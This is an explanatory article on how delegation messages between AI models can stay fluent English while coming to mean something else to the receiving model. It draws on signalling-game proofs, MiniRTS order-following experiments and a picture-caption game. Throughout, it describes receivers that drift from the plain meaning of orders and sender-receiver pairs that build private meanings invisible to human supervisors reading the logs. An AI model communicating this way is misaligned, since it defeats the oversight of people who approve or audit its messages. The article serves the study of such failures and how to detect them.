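# When delegation messages between AI models read as plain English but mean something else to the model that receives them

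## What it means for a readable instruction to lose its meaning

A delegation message is the text one AI model uses to assign a subtask to another model or to a copy of itself. In most current systems, this text is ordinary English. Suppose a model answering a question about a company's finances writes to a second model, "check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries". An accountant given this request would check the notes to the accounts and answer yes or no. The second model always adds up the revenue lines and sends back a new total instead, because during training this led to correct final answers more often than checking the notes did. The first model trained alongside it and now writes the sentence whenever it needs a total recomputed. The pair gets its questions right, but anyone reading the log would think the first model was asking whether the figures included subsidiaries.

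The example is hypothetical, but the arrangement is common. Task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller ones whose results combine into an answer. The model that splits the task and writes the messages is the sender (engineers often call it an orchestrator or lead agent), and the model that acts on a message is the receiver (a subagent). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, built on the company's Claude models. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window (the text a model can take in at once). This system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (word fragments) as a chat. Subagents send little text back, so neither the sender nor a person watching it has much chance to notice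 that a subagent has read a message oddly. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's full order history and the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Anthropic steered its research agents mainly through prompts, so its account gives no reason to suspect a private code in that system.

Reinforcement learning is where the suspicion starts. It adjusts a model's weights so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more likely, and often the reward looks only at the final result. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, wrote this down for a sender and a receiver, which they call instructor and executor. Let $o$ be the context, $m$ the message and $a$ the action. The sender picks messages with probability $I(m\mid o)$ and the receiver picks actions with probability $E(a\mid m,o)$. In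 the simplest case the receiver sees nothing but the message, and the pair's expected reward is

$$\sum_{o,m,a} p(o)\,I(m\mid o)\,E(a\mid m)\,R(o,a).$$

The reward $R(o,a)$ does not depend on the message $m$. If the sender and receiver both swap their uses of "push red" and "push blue", every term of the sum reappears under the other label and the total stays the same. The reward therefore gives no advantage to the English use of the two phrases over the reversed use. Any preference must come from the habits a model brings from pretraining on human text (its language prior), from a receiver whose weights stay fixed, or from a training penalty on moving away from a reference model.

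Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make a related argument about the chain of thought, the working that a single model writes before its answer. They prove that rewarding only correct answers sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift from human language, whereas supervised training on a fixed dataset sets one. They add that such a reward permits drift without causing it. Their experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters solving school maths problems. Reinforcement learning made the working harder for outside models to follow in two of three model families. It made almost no difference in the third, which mostly had to learn to stop after answering.

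The paper makes a point that applies directly to delegation: a model could keep writing the same working but attach different answers to it, so that the interpretation drifts although the words stay the same. The paper also proves that capping drift caps reward, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The paper measures drift over working and answers together, so a model that becomes certain of the right answer where people waver also counts as drifting, and it can earn high reward without any strange wording.

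### Why supervisors want subtasks in English

Interest in readable subtasks predates today's agents. The factored cognition hypothesis, which *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) credits to Stuhlmüller (2018), holds that tasks can be split into small and mostly independent parts. If that is right, a person who could never check a whole answer might still be able to check the pieces. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the idea to long documents by splitting the task repeatedly until each piece was small enough for a person to demonstrate or judge. The same paper acknowledges that it is an open question how many natural tasks can be split this way.

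Engineers also have a simpler reason to have agents communicate in English. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue against English as a medium for agents, but grant that it makes systems easier to interpret and debug, and lets people intervene.

These benefits depend on the receiver carrying out the subtask that the person reads. If the receiver responds to the question about subsidiaries by redoing a calculation instead of looking up the answer, a supervisor who approved the question has not examined the work the receiver actually does.

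### Fluency, legibility and faithfulness

Fluency is how natural a message is as English, judging by the text alone. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) scored it as $\log p(m)$, the log-probability that a language model with no knowledge of the task assigns to the message. Legibility is whether a competent person can form a definite reading of the message, and faithfulness is whether the receiver acts on that reading.

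Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, as some invented messages from the accounting example show.

| Message | A competent person would | The receiver | Fluent | Legible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2019 figs incl subsids? chk notes" | open the notes | opens the notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Treat the subsidiaries the same way as before" (nothing came before) | ask which treatment | asks which treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
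| "Check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries" | open the notes | recomputes the total | Yes | Yes | No |

"Faithfulness" has another established meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. In work on explanations, it means how accurately a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates it from plausibility because a fluent, persuasive explanation can still fail to reflect that process. Unfaithful explanations typically leave something out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt to answer but didn't mention it in their reasoning. A subagent could be unfaithful in this sense and still follow its instruction exactly.

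To make the definition used here precise, write $H(a\mid m,o)$ for the probability that a competent person, with the same message and the same context, would take action $a$. Faithfulness is closeness of $E$ to $H$. One simple gauge of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two,

$$\tfrac12\sum_a \lvert E(a\mid m,o)-H(a\mid m,o)\rvert,$$

which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they never overlap. If nine accountants in ten would open the notes and the tenth would recompute the total, while the subagent recomputes nine times in ten, the gap is 0.8.

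For this comparison to be fair, the person must see the same context as the receiver, since a subagent with access to earlier instructions may act sensibly in a way that baffles someone who saw only one line. The list of actions must also be coarse enough to ignore differences in skill. For example, a subagent that finds the right note by text search and an accountant who finds it by turning pages have understood the request the same way.

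Fluency depends only on the message $m$, while legibility depends on the message, the context and a human reader. Neither depends on the receiver's probabilities $E$. If a receiver that matches $H$ is replaced with one that does something else, the same message keeps the same fluency score. The same is true of any other score of the text, including a second language model's rating of whether the instruction is clear, so no such score can establish faithfulness.

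Readability scores can still give a useful warning, because legibility and faithfulness often change together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training on correctness alone lowered an automated legibility rating of the reasoning by 2.1 points, while training on faithfulness (in the explanatory sense) raised it by an average of 1.5 points. But these scores can't flag a message that has lost its meaning and still reads well.

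*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) defines a strong model's solution as intelligible if a weaker model can take over at random points without causing failure. This tests behaviour instead of scoring the text, as the argument above calls for, but it checks only whether the weaker model succeeds, not whether both models read the text the same way. A weaker model that misread a step and still reached the right answer would pass.

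*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show how readable text can be used differently from how it reads. A program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems, might write down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding ten to each result and subtracting ten from each number before using it. A reader would take "15" to mean fifteen, but the program uses it as five. The example is meant to describe one model reading back its own notes, where the same weights encode and decode the text. In delegation, the sender and receiver must both use the same code, so it matters whether they learn together on a shared reward (co-training) or are copies of one model and so share its habits from the start.

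### Meaning as the belief a message induces

Comparing $E$ with $H$ treats an instruction's meaning as a matter of what receivers do with it. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, considered that view and chose another. Their agents exchanged vectors of numbers, which the authors called "neuralese", and they wanted to translate the vectors into English without any parallel texts to learn from. They proposed that two messages mean the same if they induce the same belief about the world in a listener. For a message $z$ from a speaker in state $x_a$ to a listener in state $x_b$, the belief follows from Bayes' rule:

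$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'}p(z\mid x_a')\,p(x_a',x_b)}.$$

The best translation of a vector is the English phrase that induces beliefs closest to those the vector induces, averaged over the contexts in which the two might occur. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

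They explain the choice with a small game. One language names each of three shapes, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked large or small according to the size of the target shape. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the truest belief about the shape. But the hexagon in this game is large, and only "few" makes listeners of the coarser language pull the right lever. A translation chosen only for its effect on behaviour would therefore be "few", which leaves the listener with a false belief. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to understand the agents, so they chose translations by the beliefs they produce.

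In theory, if the average divergence between the beliefs is at most $D$, a listener who chooses the best action given its belief loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the method helped modestly on a hard case, a driving game in which a simulated human listener had to tell which of two situations a learned agent was in. The listener scored 0.57 with belief-based translations, 0.45 with a conventional translation rule, and 0.5 with random translations.

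The definition doesn't require messages to be vectors, so it also applies to English that a model uses differently from people. We can compute the belief from how people use "check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries", then again from how the orchestrator uses it. If the orchestrator writes the sentence exactly when a total needs recomputing, the two beliefs differ, and the best translation into ordinary English is "recompute the total".

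The definition leaves out the actual receiver. It derives the belief from the sender's habits $p(z\mid x_a)$, assuming that the listener knows those habits and reasons from them correctly. If the subagent were replaced with one that ignores its instructions, the "meaning" of every message would stay the same. The reward guarantee covers only listeners who act as well as their beliefs allow, but a trained subagent may respond to a phrase as a cue without forming any belief about the sender's situation. Instructions also fit the scheme awkwardly because they mainly say what to do.

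For delegation, then, the relevant comparison is between $E$ and $H$. But as the hexagon example shows, two readings of a message can lead to the same action in one context and different actions in another. Agreement between $E$ and $H$ is therefore evidence of a shared reading only if it holds across contexts where different readings would lead to different actions.

### Four things that look alike

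A fluent message followed by unexpected behaviour can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

A word's meaning may have shifted. In the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues studied, the order "create spearman" could lead the receiver to produce a swordman. They call this semantic drift, the use of messages in ways inconsistent with their ordinary meaning. Here $H$ puts most of its weight on one action, while $E$ puts substantial weight on another. The subagent that recomputes totals is an example of this.

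A true sentence may carry an extra private meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues report an example in which the caption "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures shown. A person could only guess which picture the sender meant, but the receiver trained with that sender picked correctly. They use the term "pragmatic drift" for the gap between a person's interpretation and the one the sender relies on. Here $H$ is split evenly between the two pictures, while $E$ is nearly certain. Similarly, an accounting subagent might open the notes, as the English asks, but also have learned that "the 2019 figures" means the audited set and "figures for 2019" means the draft. A supervisor could check every word of the request against what the subagent did and find no error.

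The receiver may ignore the message. Then $E(a\mid m,o)$ is the same for every $m$, so the message has no private meaning to decode. The subagent recomputes the total whatever the request contains. Such a receiver can appear faithful as long as the context alone determines the right action. Jacob and colleagues ruled this out for one of their receivers by giving it random orders. On one variant of the game, it won 33.2% of matches with random orders and 88.3% with a sender trained for that variant.

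The request may also have been ambiguous, and the receiver misunderstood it as a person might. Anthropic let early versions of its lead agent send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. $H$ is itself spread out here, and human researchers would have diverged in much the same way. The remedy was to give each subtask an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Zhou and colleagues trace such failures to the medium itself, since many different internal states of a model can end up as the same sentence. That explains how information is lost, but not why a receiver would depart from the plain reading in the same direction every time.

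Training can give an ambiguous instruction a private meaning, though. Suppose the lead agent and its subagents trained together on the quality of the final report, and reports about the 2021 car-chip shortage happened to score well. "Research the semiconductor shortage" could then come to reliably mean "study car chips" to the subagents. They would stop interpreting the instruction in different ways and the reports would improve, but the instruction in the log would remain as vague to a human reader as before.

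## Written orders in a strategy game whose meanings shifted

Jacob and colleagues trained a sender and a receiver together, rewarding them only for winning a strategy game, and then checked whether the receiver still carried out the sender's written orders. Among experiments with learned messages, this is the closest match to delegation, because the sender picks a subgoal in English, the receiver spends many steps on it, and the reward comes only at the end. They first studied a much smaller game, simple enough to solve on paper, to find out when training on a shared reward reverses the meaning of a phrase.

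### Two phrases and two buttons

The sender sees a triangle or a square, with equal chance, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The receiver sees only the phrase and pushes a red or a blue button. The pair earns 1 point if the receiver pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square, and nothing otherwise. Researchers call this a Lewis signalling game, after the philosopher David Lewis.

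Each player has one adjustable probability. The sender's, $\theta_I$, is the probability that it asks for the correct button, and the receiver's, $\theta_E$, is the probability that it pushes the button named in the phrase. The pair scores perfectly if both are 1, when the phrases have their plain English meanings, or if both are 0, when those meanings are swapped. Semantic drift in this game means that $\theta_E$ starts above ½ and ends below it.

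The pair succeeds when both players follow English or both reverse it, so its chance of success is $\theta_I\theta_E+(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$. Jacob and colleagues work with half of this,

$$J=\tfrac12\theta_I\theta_E+\tfrac12(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E),$$

which slows the learning down but doesn't change where it leads. The gradients, which give the direction of improvement for each player, are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_I}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_E}=\theta_I-\tfrac12.$$

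Each player's next step therefore depends on the other player's habits, not its own. If the receiver usually obeys, the sender gains by asking for the correct button more often. If the sender usually asks for the wrong button, the receiver gains by disobeying.

When both players learn in very small steps, we can treat their numbers as changing continuously, with the two gradients as their rates of change. Adding the rates gives

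$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_I+\theta_E-1)=\theta_I+\theta_E-1.$$

A quantity that grows at a rate equal to itself keeps its sign, so both numbers end at 1 if $\theta_I+\theta_E$ starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below 1. This result, the paper's Proposition 1, means that a pair can drift even when its receiver begins by following the English meaning more than half the time.

Suppose the receiver starts at $\theta_E=0.7$ and the sender at $\theta_I=0.2$. The sum is 0.9, so the pair should drift. Solving the equations gives

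$$\theta_E(t)=\tfrac12-0.05e^{t}+0.25e^{-t},\qquad \theta_I(t)=\tfrac12-0.05e^{t}-0.25e^{-t}.$$

At first the sender learns from a mostly obedient receiver and improves its orders, while the receiver learns from a mostly mistaken sender and obeys less. The receiver falls below ½ when $e^{2t}=5$, at $t=\tfrac12\ln 5\approx0.8$, when the sender has only reached 0.28. Because the receiver now mostly disobeys, the sender moves away from English too, and both numbers fall to 0. "Push red" then means blue, and the pair never makes a mistake. If the sender starts at 0.4 instead, it rises above ½ at about $t=0.55$, before the receiver can fall below it. The receiver dips to 0.67 before both numbers rise to 1, and "push red" keeps its English meaning.

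The sender that starts at 0.2 is giving bad orders in plain English, not using a private code, and an obedient receiver would lose by following them. The pair begins with a 38% chance of success, which is worse than guessing. To improve, either the sender can learn to give better orders or the receiver can learn to do the opposite of what it is told. The player whose starting habit is closer to ½ is the one that changes. Drift in this game therefore begins as a way to compensate for poor strategy.

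Freezing the receiver removes the second way out. With $\theta_E$ fixed at 0.7, the sender's gradient stays at 0.2, so $\theta_I$ climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1. The sender settles on English, but the pair succeeds at most 70% of the time because the receiver still pushes the wrong button 30% of the time.

| Start | Players that learn | "Push red" ends up producing | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
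| $\theta_E=0.7$, $\theta_I=0.2$ | Both | Blue, always | 100% |
| $\theta_E=0.7$, $\theta_I=0.4$ | Both | Red, always | 100% |
| $\theta_E=0.7$, $\theta_I=0.2$ | Sender only | Red, 70% of the time | 70% |

A designer who looked only at the score would prefer the first row to the third. Some current agent systems keep their subagents frozen, and the same trade-off may apply to them. Freezing the receiver also protects less when the sender has more than two phrases to choose from. The receiver's reading of each phrase can't change, but the sender can still learn to favour phrases that the receiver already reads in an unusual way.

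### One receiver with several senders

As a remedy that lets the receiver keep learning, Jacob and colleagues propose training it on several tasks at once. They add a second task with the rewards reversed, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own sender, and the two senders share one receiver. $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ are the probabilities that the first and second senders say "push red" on seeing a triangle (and "push blue" on seeing a square). Senders that give good orders in English have $\theta_{I1}=1$ for the first task and $\theta_{I2}=0$ for the second.

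Under Proposition 2, the receiver doesn't drift if it starts above ½ and the two senders start at the same value, whatever that value is.

The earlier bad start shows why. Let the receiver begin at 0.7 and both senders at 0.2. On seeing a triangle, both senders usually say "push blue". That is the wrong order in the first task, so the first task pushes the receiver towards disobedience. It is the right order in the second task, where the pair already succeeds 62% of the time, so the second task pushes the receiver towards obedience. The receiver's rate of change is

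$$\frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\tfrac12(\theta_{I1}-\theta_{I2}),$$

which is zero at the start because the two pushes cancel. Meanwhile both senders are learning from a receiver that mostly obeys, so $\theta_{I1}$ rises and $\theta_{I2}$ falls. As soon as they separate, the receiver begins to move towards English too. Until one of the numbers reaches 0 or 1, its path is

$$\theta_E(t)=\tfrac12+\left(\theta_E^{(0)}-\tfrac12\right)\cosh\!\left(t/\sqrt2\right),$$

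where $\theta_E^{(0)}$ is the receiver's starting value. The senders' starting value doesn't appear in it.

The cancellation depends on the senders starting at the same value. If they start at different values, the same equations predict drift whenever $\theta_{I2}$ exceeds $\theta_{I1}$ by more than $\sqrt2\,(\theta_E^{(0)}-\tfrac12)$, which is about 0.28 for a receiver at 0.7. Senders that start at 0.2 and 0.6 are far enough apart to reverse how the receiver interprets English, because each sender mostly gives the wrong orders for its own task and so neither task pushes the receiver to obey.

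Jacob and colleagues stress how simple their players are. Each player is described by a single number, which builds in the assumption that different phrases should produce different behaviour. The receiver can't, for instance, learn to obey "push red" while misreading "push blue". The receiver also can't tell which task it is in. If it could, it might obey in one task and do the opposite in the other. The shared game would then split into two, and Proposition 1 would apply to each. A subagent that can tell from its context what kind of job it has been given could do the same, so serving many tasks may protect it less than the proof suggests.

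### From two buttons to an army

For a realistic test, Jacob and colleagues used an existing game and set of recordings. The game was MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game that Hu, Gong and colleagues had adapted for *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019). A player mines resources, constructs buildings, trains units and tries to destroy the opponent's base while seeing only part of the map. The seven unit types counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, spearmen are effective against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen.

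Hu and colleagues paired people up to play against scripted opponents. One person wrote orders in free-form English but couldn't control the units. The other controlled the units, and their job was to carry out the orders rather than to win. The pairs played 5,392 games, which yielded 76,045 pairs of an order and its execution. A typical game had 14 orders, and each order led to roughly seven low-level actions.

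The recordings are useful because they show how people act on each order, which the previous section wrote as $H(a\mid m,o)$. To make the recordings reliable, Hu and colleagues let the person giving orders warn a partner who didn't follow them. They also required new players to pass a trial in which scripts checked, for example, that someone told to build a barracks had built one.

They then trained a sender and a receiver by behaviour cloning, or imitating recorded human choices. A pair that passed orders in English won 57.9% of its games and lost 30.5% against a model that imitated the human actions without orders. They left reinforcement learning to future work. They reported that their receiver sometimes acted without instructions, partly because some of the people it imitated had done so and partly because it had failed to learn how actions depend on orders. In the two-button game's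 terms, the receiver started well below $\theta_E=1$.

Jacob and colleagues started with the same two models, already trained by imitation, and trained them further with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The models are tiny by current standards, with 2.8 million parameters in the sender and 2.4 million in the receiver. But the receiver has to pick an action for every unit, and there can be as many as $10^{24}$ combinations in a turn.

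The sender could only choose from the 500 orders that people had used most often. In Hu and colleagues' data, the most common were "Attack.", "Send all peasants to mine." and "Build a workshop." Training could change when the sender used an order and how the receiver responded to it, but not its wording, so any drift had to be in meaning. Other experiments use a training penalty to keep messages fluent, which the fixed list made unnecessary here.

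For the multitask version, Jacob and colleagues changed the table of attack strengths to create variants of the game. Under the original rules, for example, neither swordmen nor spearmen can damage dragons, but in variant B swordmen can and spearmen still can't. One receiver played the original game and variants B and C, with a separate sender for each. All three senders started as copies of the same imitation-trained model, which matches the equal start in Proposition 2.

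### Win rates with familiar and unfamiliar senders

On the original rules, the imitation-trained pair won 30.3% of its games against a pool of scripted opponents. Training the pair together on this one game raised that to 65.7%, and the multitask receiver, paired with its own sender for this game, won 76.5%. But on variant H, the single-task pair did better than the multitask pair, winning 82.2% of its games compared with 79.4%. With three times the training, its lead grew, and the win rates were 91.4% and 83.5%.

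To test for drift, Jacob and colleagues paired each trained receiver with a sender it had not trained with. One of these senders was the original imitation-trained model, which uses orders as the human players did. They reasoned that a receiver whose language had drifted less should do better with this model. The table gives win rates, in percent, under the original rules.

| Receiver | Training | With its own sender | With the imitation-trained sender | Drop |
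|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Standard | 65.7 | 48.4 | 17.3 |
| Multitask | Standard | 76.5 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| Single-task | Three times as long | 86.9 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Multitask | Three times as long | 90.6 | 67.2 | 23.4 |

The multitask receiver does better with the unfamiliar sender at both lengths of training, and Jacob and colleagues take this as evidence of less drift. But the new sender is also a weaker strategist. It learned from people who were often playing badly, and with its original partner it lost or drew about 70% of its games. Even a receiver that understood every order perfectly would win less often when the orders were poor. The drops in the last column therefore reflect both misunderstanding and poor orders, and the win rates alone can't separate the two.

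After standard training, the multitask receiver leads by 12.3 points with the imitation-trained sender, whose orders are unfamiliar, and by 10.8 points when each receiver has its own sender. Most of its lead therefore doesn't depend on unfamiliar orders and could come from handling its units better.

A different comparison, between receivers that played the same number of games, supports the paper's interpretation more strongly. "Standard" training meant 15,000 games for each set of rules, so the multitask receiver, with three sets, played 45,000 games, as did the single-task receiver that trained three times as long. The single-task pair is 10.4 points better when each receiver has its own sender (86.9% against 76.5%), but its receiver does slightly worse with the imitation-trained sender (59.2% against 60.7%). More of the single-task pair's success therefore depended on the two models staying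 together. This is what we would expect if they had adjusted to each other's use of words, though they might also have adjusted to each other's strategy.

Jacob and colleagues also tested senders trained on three further variants, D, E and F, which neither receiver had played. With standard training, the single-task receiver won between 57.5% and 74.8% of these games and the multitask receiver between 72.9% and 88.3%. The new senders were better strategists for these games, which removes part of the problem. But the multitask receiver had practised under several sets of rules, which may have helped it fight under new ones whatever the orders were. We know it still depended on suitable orders, because random orders cut its win rate sharply, as described earlier, and on variant D a sender trained for a different variant cut it to 41%. Jacob and colleagues report no such control for the single-task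 receiver, so its lower scores could come from misreading the orders or from paying less attention to them.

### When obedience loses games

Later work on the same game drew the opposite conclusion from falling win rates. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) wanted a receiver that would follow a person's orders even when the orders were bad. They expected such a receiver to lose more games when given worse orders, so they treated a steady win rate under bad orders as a sign of disobedience.

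Xu and colleagues trained one receiver first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with winning as the only goal and no orders. It won 57.5% of its games without orders and 53.3% with random ones. A receiver trained only by imitation won 12.3% with random orders. Xu and colleagues also tested both receivers with the best sender that Hu and colleagues had released, the same kind that Jacob and colleagues used in their first test. This sender gave orders as people do. With it, the receiver trained on winning won 43.6% of its games, and the imitation-trained receiver, which was more obedient, won 7.8%.

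By this standard, the multitask receiver's better results with the imitation-trained sender could mean that it followed orders less closely. Xu and colleagues' figures can't confirm this, because the two studies used different opponents and trained their receivers differently. But the figures do show that we can't judge how closely a receiver follows an unfamiliar sender's orders from its win rate unless we also know how good those orders are.

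Xu and colleagues dealt with this by writing a script that read the enemy's army from the game's hidden state and ordered the units that would beat it. A second script ordered the worst units. A receiver that takes the orders at their English meaning should win with the first script and lose with the second. The receiver trained with their own method, which alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation, won 92.6% of games with the first script and 0.9% with the second. The receiver trained only on winning won 89.3% and 15.9%, so it still followed the English meaning of orders more than the test with random orders had suggested.

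*Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later replaced the script with a pretrained language model, prompted with the same kind of information about the enemy. Either the script or the language model would have suited Jacob and colleagues' test, since both give good orders and use words with their ordinary meanings.

People who play alongside these receivers may not notice much difference between them. Xu and colleagues asked 30 student volunteers to try four receivers and rank them by how well they followed commands. The receiver trained only to win came last, but the average ranks ranged only from 2.3 to 2.8.

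### How "swordman" moved towards "spearman"

Jacob and colleagues also tested more directly how the receivers interpreted orders. They gave randomly drawn orders to the single-task and multitask receivers and recorded what each one did. They kept the cases in which the order named a unit and included a word such as "build" or "train", and the receiver then trained any unit. From these they made a table of how often each named unit led to each trained unit. If a receiver always trained the unit named in the order, only the table's diagonal would have nonzero entries.

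For each unit named in an order, the shares of the different units trained add up to 1. The paper sums the shares that went to a unit other than the one named, over all the units in the table, and gets 2.98 for the single-task receiver and 1.98 for the multitask receiver. If the table covers all seven unit types, the single-task receiver trained the wrong unit 43% of the time and the multitask receiver 28% of the time, counting each type equally. This is better evidence than a win rate because it compares the order with what the receiver did and doesn't depend on the sender's skill as a strategist.

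Some words shifted in meaning more than others, notably "swordman", which moved towards spearman. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. Early in training, a receiver told to build a swordman will sometimes train a spearman by mistake. If these mistakes lead to more wins, reinforcement learning makes them more likely, until training a spearman becomes the normal response. As in the two-button game, the receiver improves the result by departing from a suboptimal order.

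The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the attack strengths in its table don't confirm it. Swordmen and spearmen have the same total strength across the five unit types listed, and swordmen have the advantage when the two fight each other. If spearmen are stronger overall, the reason must be something else, perhaps cost or speed. A direct check would be to make swordmen the better unit and see whether the drift reverses.

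The totals also probably overstate how far meanings had shifted. Jacob and colleagues sent orders at random, so some must have arrived when the receiver couldn't carry them out. Only a blacksmith produces swordmen and only a barracks produces spearmen, so a receiver with a barracks but no blacksmith might train a spearman when ordered to build a swordman, even if it hadn't confused the two words. The receiver's actions also depend on its last five orders, so it may build a unit in response to an earlier one. And the comparison leaves out the imitation-trained receiver that both of the others started from, so we don't know how many of these errors existed before reinforcement learning.

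A comparison of different orders in the same situation was still missing. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) provides one in a related game, MicroRTS. The sender chose from 16 fixed commands with readable names, and the receiver trained both to win and to meet a measurable criterion for each command. By the end of training, the receiver met each command's criterion at least 75% of the time, close to the 80% target, so by that measure it had learned to follow all of them.

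Leenders and colleagues then froze the receiver, brought games to the same kind of mid-game position, and changed one command at a time. When they ordered heavy units, every new military unit was heavy, compared with none under the reference command. But "OFFENSE", which had met its criterion 79% of the time, didn't move the army forward. The command was only available once an army existed, and in most of those situations the receiver met the criterion whatever it was told. The researchers conclude that obedience should be estimated by comparing two commands in the same state. Their results come from a single training run, but one run is enough to show that a command can have a high success rate without having any effect.

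The same comparison would make the case of "swordman" much clearer. A tester could save a position in which the player owns both a barracks and a blacksmith, then use it to test the receiver with three separate orders: "build a swordman", "build a spearman" and something unrelated. If the receiver trains spearmen after the first two orders but not the third, it has come to read "swordman" as spearman. If it trains spearmen after all three, the orders are having no effect.

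### How much varied training helps

Multitask training reduced the total number of wrong units by about a third, probably for the reason behind Proposition 2: a misreading that helps in one task hurts in another. Building a spearman instead of a swordman may help under the original rules, but in variant B it leaves the player without a unit that can fight dragons. According to the proof, multitask training should remove drift completely, but much of the mismatch remained in MiniRTS. Some of that mismatch may have nothing to do with drift.

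Jacob and colleagues trained each model with several random seeds and chose which versions to evaluate by their results over 100 games. The table therefore describes selected models, and different words might have changed meaning in another run. Sullivan and Koller found that models trained to reason in text also drifted differently in each training run.

Another remedy is to keep human examples in the training. In the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues add an imitation penalty to the reward for winning. With a weight of 0.5 on this penalty, the win rate under random orders fell from 53.3% to 34.3%, which they interpret as more obedience, while the win rate without orders fell only from 57.5% to 54.9%. Raising the weight to 2 lowered these rates to 28.9% and 48.4%, so the further gain in obedience came with a larger loss of playing strength.

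Varying the orders isn't enough to produce this effect. When Xu and colleagues used random orders during the reinforcement learning phase of their own method, the receiver learned to ignore orders because following them rarely helped it win. In Jacob and colleagues' version, each variant had a sender that was learning to give useful orders for that variant, so the shared receiver could benefit from following them.

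## True captions that only the trained partner fully understood

If a receiver trains a spearman when told to build a swordman, anyone watching can see the mismatch. A private meaning is harder to notice when the message is true and the receiver's response doesn't contradict it. Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether training could produce such messages. In their key experiment, the sender could only choose among captions that people had written for a picture, so every message was fluent and true. The receiver that trained with the sender still came to identify the picture more often than people did.

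### The picture game

The sender (the paper's "speaker") sees two pictures, one of which is the target, and writes a short message. The receiver (the "listener") sees the same pictures and the message, then picks one of the pictures, so a random guess is right half the time. Both players earn 1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one.

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 synthetic scenes with several human-written captions each. The captions for one scene include "Jenny is scared of the bear" and "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire". The researchers built a difficult test from 1,000 pairs of similar pictures, and all the results below come from it.

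At first, people played both parts. When the sender passed on one of the target's captions at random, the other person found the target 81% of the time. When the sender could see both pictures and choose a caption accordingly, the success rate rose to 97%. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the results suggest that the captions allow nearly perfect play if the sender chooses well.

The artificial senders played with three kinds of receiver:

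- The co-trained receiver (the "joint listener") learned alongside the sender, so each sender had its own.
- The frozen receiver (the "fixed listener") learned beforehand from human captions. A simple rule chose the caption that shared the fewest words with the other picture's captions. Its weights then stayed fixed.
- People made 400 judgements for each sender. The researchers mixed the messages of similar senders so that nobody could learn one sender's habits.

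Both artificial receivers turn the message and each picture into vectors, then pick the picture whose vector best matches the message.

### Ways of training the sender

One sender started with no English and developed a code from 100 symbols. The others built on a captioner, a network trained to describe a single picture. Some updated the captioner's weights using the reward alone, the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the captioner's original outputs, or the reward mixed with further caption training. Others, called rerankers, kept the captioner fixed, drew 20 captions from it, and learned which one to send.

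The product-of-experts reranker merges the two pictures into one vector and learns which captions match it, while the noisy-channel reranker compares a caption with each picture separately and estimates which picture a receiver would pick.

The table gives success rates in percent, along with the fluency score $\log p(m)$, where a number closer to zero means more fluent.

| Sender | Co-trained receiver | Frozen receiver | People | $\log p(m)$ |
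|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 98 | – | 50 | – |
| Captioner alone | 77 | 73 | 78 | −8.63 |
| Captioner trained on reward | 82 | 63 | 62 | −442.00 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 | −11.75 |
| Reward mixed with a little caption training | 94 | 71 | 71 | −18.08 |
| Reward mixed with more caption training | 90 | 69 | 69 | −10.68 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 92 | 81 | 81 | −10.18 |
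| The same, favouring the captioner's likelier captions | 91 | 83 | 78 | −8.95 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83 | 84 | 86 | −10.02 |

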